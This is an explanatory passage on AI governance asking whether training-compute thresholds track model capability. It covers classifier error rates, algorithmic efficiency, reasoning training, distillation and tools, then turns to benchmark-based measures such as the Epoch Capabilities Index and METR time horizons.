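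Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores is sensible when the figure is missing, but using that estimate as evidence that compute predicts scores is circular. Epoch judged GPT-4.1 to be above 10²⁵ FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5, so citing it as a capable model above the threshold would count its performance twice. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a contributor explains that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. The data are therefore thinnest for the models most relevant to the laws.

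### The threshold as a classifier

Treating a threshold as a classifier, a rule that sorts models into two groups, can help a regulator see how many models it would put on the wrong side. A correlation doesn't give that number. A hit is a highly capable model above the threshold. A miss is a highly capable model below it, and a false alarm is a model above it that lacks the capability of concern. The rule is also right when it leaves out a less capable model.

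The following example illustrates the comparison and does not estimate how well the laws work. It covers the models available at the end of July 2025, just before GPT-5 came out, and combines Ho and colleagues' scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates from the mid-2025 list. Grok 4 came out too late for that list, so its compute figure is from Epoch AI's overview of its research. The best score at the time was 2.51.

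| Model | Capability score | Distance from best | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0 | Above 10²⁵, no figure |
| o4-mini | 2.47 | 0.04 | Probably below 10²⁵ |
| o3-mini | 2.29 | 0.22 | Probably below 10²⁵ |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.23 | Above 10²⁵, no figure |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 0.25 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 0.29 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
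| o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.35 | Probably below 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.54 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.74 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 0.84 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0.91 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The example counts o1 and o3 as below 10²⁶ because no Epoch estimate put either above it. A model is "capable" if its score is within a chosen distance of the best score. At the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 a year, a distance of 0.1 is about two months of progress, 0.3 about six and a half months, and 0.55 a year.

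| "Capable" means within | Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Rightly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of the best | 10²⁵ | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.1 of the best | 10²⁶ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 of the best | 10²⁵ | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.3 of the best | 10²⁶ | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.55 of the best | 10²⁵ | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.55 of the best | 10²⁶ | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Under the middle definition of "capable", the European threshold of 10²⁵ caught ten models, including five of the seven capable ones. The American threshold of 10²⁶ missed five of the seven but produced no false alarms. A stricter definition gives the European threshold more false alarms, because most of the models above it no longer count as capable. The American threshold misses more models under a looser definition, because the additional capable models all fall below it.

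The number of false alarms depends on the date as much as on the definition. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 2.65. With the distance still at 0.3, its release removed o3-mini, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the capable group. False alarms at 10²⁵ rose from five to eight among the same 13 models, none of which had changed.

All of the models that the 10²⁵ threshold misses are small reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, and training totals don't include that compute. Epoch inferred that these models were below the threshold from their size rather than from a published total. Epoch thought Claude Opus 4 had used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at the lower figure the American threshold would miss it too. Some of the other Claude compute figures are estimates based on benchmark scores, which probably makes the thresholds look slightly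 more accurate than they are.

The sample also consists of well-known models. If it included the thousands of small, weak models that developers have released, either threshold could classify nearly every model correctly, simply because it would rightly exclude so many weak ones. The overall success rate is therefore a poor guide. A regulator would learn more from the share of capable models that the threshold misses and the share of flagged models that are false alarms.

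False alarms are likely to become more common as budgets grow, because more models will cross the thresholds and few of them can be near the frontier at any one time. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts for the end of 2028 of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶.

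### Do the best models use the most compute?

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and performance was changing too fast for a fixed threshold. Hooker plotted two years of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. More and more models with over 13 billion parameters were scoring below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters.

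These comparisons use parameter counts, while the laws set thresholds in operations. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* notes that the number of operations also depends on the number of training tokens. Hooker's plot also compares the best small model with every large one, so it shows that size doesn't guarantee a good model, but not how often a typical small model outperforms a large one.

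Hooker's point holds up when researchers count operations. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute used to train a major developer's model that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over their sample. Their count excludes the compute used to train any larger model that the smaller one learned from. Hooker's more recent paper, *On the slow death of scaling*, appeared as companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware, according to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026).

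The reply to this objection is that lawmakers want to find the leading models, and large but weak models do little harm to that aim. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, accepted that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argued that frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". New dangers would therefore probably appear first in models above a high threshold. The article also noted that GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal capabilities and similar amounts of training compute. Both sides could be right about the models of 2024, since a regulator may not mind that an 8-billion-parameter model beats an older, larger one if neither is close to the best.

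In 2025, GPT-5 outscored models that were probably trained with more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. GPT-5 also outscored Grok 4, which had the largest training run Epoch knew of. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5's compute is close, GPT-5 used less than an eighth as much compute as Grok 4.

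Hooker's objection looks stronger on the 2025 models, even when compute is measured in FLOP. In the classifier example, o4-mini scored well above Claude Opus 4, although Epoch thought o4-mini had used less than 10²⁵ FLOP and Opus 4 had used 1.5 × 10²⁶. But a different mix of tests could narrow the gap in scores or reverse it. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that used images.

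The largest models may have fallen behind only temporarily. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* presents the argument that growth in pretraining had paused rather than stopped, because companies were short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. It cites an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than its predecessors.

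### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The best evidence on the models of 2026 comes from a developer. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some were well below that figure. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, gives the company's record of pretraining loss.

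Developers usually keep training compute secret. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison 2025). The new statement covers most of a year's releases and doesn't depend on guessing compute from benchmark scores. It is direct evidence that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold can miss models at the frontier, and McCandlish used it to argue for a lower legal threshold.

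McCandlish didn't say which models were below 10²⁶ or give a total for any of them. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training. It could still exclude generating synthetic data, which the EU counts, or earlier training that a developer reused in a new model, so a regulator could put a model over 10²⁶ when Anthropic counts it as under.

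"Most" is also consistent with the very best models being above the line. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suggested that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, had probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had probably used less. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ for Mythos, based on assumptions about chips and training time. These are outsiders' guesses, and the disclosure is a reason to be wary of them.

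If Nesov's guesses are right, the 10²⁶ threshold missed Claude Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview, the more capable model that followed, used more compute and was above the threshold. Both Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds would then be partly right. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives approximate scores for the two models, read from a chart of Anthropic's own version of ECI, which isn't directly comparable with Epoch's. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 153. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, scored about 161, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

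## Controlled studies: capability gained without more counted training compute

Released models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability, but comparing them rarely shows why, because each developer changes its data, design and post-training together. To isolate causes, researchers retrain small models with one ingredient changed, or compare a large model with a close relative. Some of the gains they have found come from using training compute better. Others come from compute that the legal totals leave out, such as the compute used to train a larger model that a smaller one learns from, or to run a model while it answers.

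### Better methods and better data

Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, according to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models and adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss. In their version, a later model counts as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really has:

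N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + d. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That puts a + d at about 0.99, or a 2.7-fold gain per year, which later writers usually round to three.

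Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the gain is about 22,000-fold, although nothing in the dataset directly shows a gain that large. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better data, and it assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

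Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older ones. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9, so combining separately reported improvements in this way exaggerates progress.

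The larger gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold. Rebalancing parameters and training text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, gave another 3.7-fold reduction, and the remaining changes gave a 2.6-fold reduction. The combined reduction is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

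This is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the calculation uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for 2023. If the pattern holds, though, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions was a few inventions whose benefits grew with training compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole period's progress at only about 20-fold. The measured rate also depends on the baseline architecture. In their example, a series of ever-larger modern models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

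Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and newest data together cut it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains.

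Patel and Han give reasons why their figures may not hold for frontier models. A small model has little spare capacity, so it benefits more than a large one from carefully filtered text. Many advances in model design also did little to improve efficiency at small scale but allowed very large training runs to proceed without breakdowns. Still, their result gives a rough estimate of the effect of data quality, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

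### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is relative to a reference year or model. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ FLOP after t years. This falls to 10²⁵ FLOP when 3ᵗ = 10, after about 2.1 years.

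The answer depends heavily on the rate. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his guess might change from day to day.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and examines the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. The median efficiency gain was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. This measures how quickly later models match an existing capability level with less compute, which is easier than reaching that level first, partly because the later developer can learn from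 the earlier model.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Time for a cost of 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 2.1 years |
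| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of leading models, without distilled ones | About 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | About 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest come from small pretraining experiments, and the highest include post-training and distillation. A regulator who wants to know how soon many developers could match today's best model would need something closer to the MIRI figure, despite its noise. Gundlach and colleagues also found that efficiency gains depend on scale, so no single figure applies to both small and large training runs.

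### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers now use it to teach models to reason at length before answering, which can improve scores far more than the extra compute would suggest. In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o reasoning training. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

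The researchers judged that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. Mertens and colleagues' figures for MMLU-Pro support this, since by those figures 10% more compute would raise a score of 48% by less than one point. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is another example, this time with a known starting model. Its reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

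Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) expresses such gains as equivalent increases in pretraining compute. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the point on the curve that matched o1's score, and divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's. The ratio was about nine on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and models, the estimates ranged from one to 100, with a central value of about ten. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain.

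The sum of pretraining and post-training compute is therefore a poor measure of how much post-training improved the model. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ for reasoning training, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁵. If reasoning training raises the score on some test as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, the model scores like one pretrained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer had used the extra 3 × 10²⁴ for more pretraining instead, the total would be the same, but the model would hardly be any better.

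Giving each operation of reinforcement learning a higher weight would not fully solve this, because its value depends on the model it starts from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control all of the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. In runs with four of the model sizes, they found this relationship:

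R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on one attempt. C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The first term depends on L, the loss after pretraining, and a lower loss gives a higher score. The second term depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds g to the score, and g is larger for models pretrained on more text.

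Pretraining loss predicted the final score closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. This supports the older theory, since pretraining still mattered after reinforcement learning was added. But the best way to split the budget changed with its size. Under the fitted formula, the ideal share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same general pattern. All these models are far smaller than the ones the laws are aimed at.

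The returns from reinforcement learning also level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) models the pass rate as an S-shaped curve in reinforcement learning compute, with a ceiling that more compute can't raise. The large early gains came when developers were using little compute for this stage. By 2025, according to Epoch AI and its co-authors, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, a pace that would soon make it most of total training compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a much less favorable assessment of the method, which its title calls extremely inefficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have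 probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3.

Companies have relied on post-training to improve their models. SemiAnalysis says in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and Epoch AI thought o3 might have been built on GPT-4.1 instead. Anthropic also credits reinforcement learning for part of its progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

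### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary training text shows only which word came next, while the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word. The student therefore gets more information from each example, so it needs less training to reach a given level of performance.

Epoch AI and its co-authors describe an early case, DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Training DistilBERT this way required training BERT first, so the apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out most of the compute involved. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, the two runs together took 103, plus whatever BERT used to generate predictions for DistilBERT to learn from.

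Much of the compute that distillation appears to save is thus counted in another model's total. Whether or not a count should combine related models, a distilled model will usually be more capable than one would predict from its own training compute. Distillation is common. For example, Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth.

Training on text that another model has written works similarly, and generating that text can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Even a count that includes this compute, as the EU's does, doesn't measure the quality of the model that wrote the text.

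Distillation spreads capability more than it extends it. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to get similar results with less compute, but not to get better results with the same 10²⁵. The student model still needs a good teacher model to learn from. Distillation also doesn't fully explain progress, because Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate excluded distilled models. In practice, spreading and extending capability are hard to separate, since developers can distil a strong model and then improve the student with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought there was some chance that o3 had partly learned from GPT-4.5 in this way.

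### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding can make a model more capable after training has finished. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds results back to it and lets it work in many steps. A model that can run code can check its own arithmetic, and one that can search the web can look up facts instead of relying only on its training.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving a model after pretraining and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI summarises their results as usually fivefold to thirtyfold for a single technique. These were rough calculations, based on the models and benchmarks of the time. It would be unwise to multiply the gains from several techniques, because Gundlach and colleagues'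 combined gains fell far short of the product of the separate ones.

More recent models show the same effect. Epoch AI and its co-authors found that o3 scored much higher with tools than without them. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, were the same in both conditions, so training compute can't explain any of the difference. The same researchers also cite Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic's models can use outside tools and databases, as a case where design choices made a model much better at programming.

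A developer may have trained the model to use tools, and the law would count that training. But it can't count later improvements to the software around the model, which someone outside the company may write months after release.

### Thinking time and repeated attempts

A finished model can also use more compute on each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, lets users turn "extended thinking" on or off and limit its length. In Epoch AI's tests, thinking made the output 10 to 20 times as long, and higher limits tended to bring larger gains. Epoch assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and compared the older model, the newer one without thinking, and the newer one with thinking. The added training and the thinking time each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain were tenfold, each would account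 for a roughly threefold gain.

The tenfold figure for reasoning models therefore includes both compute that the developer counts during training and compute that users pay for afterwards.

Repeated attempts are another way to use more compute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 10%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 81%. The user benefits only if there is a way to recognise the right answer. This is easy for a program that either works or crashes, but much harder for an essay or a laboratory plan. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the formula overestimates the chance of success.

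Shen and colleagues measured the share of puzzles their chess models solved on a single attempt and the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the single-attempt share. In the larger models it hardly changed the 16-attempt share, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pretraining often raised it. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Of two models with equal total compute, the one with more reinforcement learning might therefore score higher on single attempts but lower on 16.

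The same weights can thus be more or less capable depending on the tools, time and number of attempts they get, while their training compute stays the same. The size of the difference also varies by subject. Longer reasoning helps a great deal with competition mathematics, but Epoch AI found little benefit on a creative-writing benchmark or on one for identifying where a photograph was taken.

### Whether compute still ranks models

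Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this, because the developers with the largest budgets can usually use a better method too, which improves the best models along with the rest. If every developer's methods become three times as efficient, each one's effective compute triples and their order stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the argument, since the most important improvements helped large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI and its co-authors criticized the plain sum but expected the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute.

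The argument works only if developers have similar methods. Otherwise the order of models by capability depends on efficiency multiplied by compute, and a developer with five times the efficiency can build a more capable model than a rival with three times the compute. Mertens and colleagues' 41-fold spread suggests that such differences are common across the market. They are probably smaller among the leading companies, but those companies keep their best methods secret, and their models' compute budgets are fairly close, so even a smaller difference could change the order.

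The models of autumn 2026 are consistent with either view. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Astra also had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable was ahead on software engineering. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, a new record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

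Ten times the compute adds roughly ten points on that index, so an eight-point lead would take about six times Astra's compute if methods were unchanged. Either Anthropic ran a far larger training run than any in Epoch's data, or it got much more capability from each operation. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic's December statement didn't give the model's total training compute.

Even if training compute ranked models perfectly by capability at each date, a fixed threshold would correspond to different levels of capability over time. The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since, training with 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP then. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, the equivalent is more than 10²⁹ FLOP. At the slower rate, the capability that 10²⁶ FLOP represented in 2023 now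 takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold.

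## Behavioural tests: how capability is estimated directly

Testing a finished model works even when the developer keeps its training totals secret, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2. It also measures gains that a FLOP count doesn't reflect. But the result depends on which problems evaluators choose, how they score them, and how hard they try to get the model to do well.

### From one benchmark to a combined score

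A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It can separate models only over a limited range, because weak models all score near zero on a very hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer rank them. Evaluators then move on to new tests, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common.

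Ho and colleagues get round this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

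On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o, which has a capability of 1.77 on this scale, should score about 22%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score about 79%. Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point with WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, which has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula gives WinoGrande scores of 85% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of nearly 60 points on the first test but only eight on WinoGrande.

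The evaluator knows the scores and works backwards to the capability. If a new model scores 60% on the first benchmark, its estimated capability is 2.2 + ln(0.6/0.4)/3, or about 2.34. If it also scores 35% on a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 2.8 and a slope of 2, that score implies a capability of about 2.49, and the best estimate is somewhere between the two. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes for all their models and benchmarks together. A computer adjusted these values until the formula's predictions were as close as possible to the real scores.

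According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) now uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the method that builds uncertainty into the results. An index score has no meaning by itself, but readers can look up how models with that score perform on particular tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of mathematics competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder collection. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

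The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are of little use. On the benchmark with a slope of 3, going from 50% to 51% adds 0.013 to the estimate of capability, but going from 98% to 99% adds 0.23. A single badly written question could therefore shift the estimate by as much as the frontier usually advances in about five months.

Combining benchmarks assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false, but they use the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The capability score also closely tracks the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which evaluators measure with different tasks (R² = 0.85). But a model with an ordinary capability score could still be unusually good at one dangerous task,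 and the score wouldn't show it. Some of the underlying benchmark results also come from outside testers who gave different models different tools, so the capability score partly reflects how well each tester ran the tests.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

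METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When nobody has produced a reliable time, METR uses an estimate.

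The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR (2026) gives the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI formula with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, except that each model, rather than each test, has its own slope.

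A model with a 50% horizon h of four hours and a β of 1 should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Evaluators also report the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or one hour in this case. If β were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours. Both horizons are therefore useful to somebody who needs reliable work.

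The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

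METR estimates the uncertainty in h by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time and recording how much h changes. For recent models, h varies widely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The uncertainty is large mainly because there are few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the completion times of long tasks are more often guesses.

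The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. In one check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the model's failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the original curve and raised the estimate. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

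The trend over time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between people. Time horizons are therefore more useful to a regulator for tracking how fast the frontier is moving than for deciding whether a particular model is above a threshold.

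### METR's results of November 2026

By spring 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR then added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. But the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

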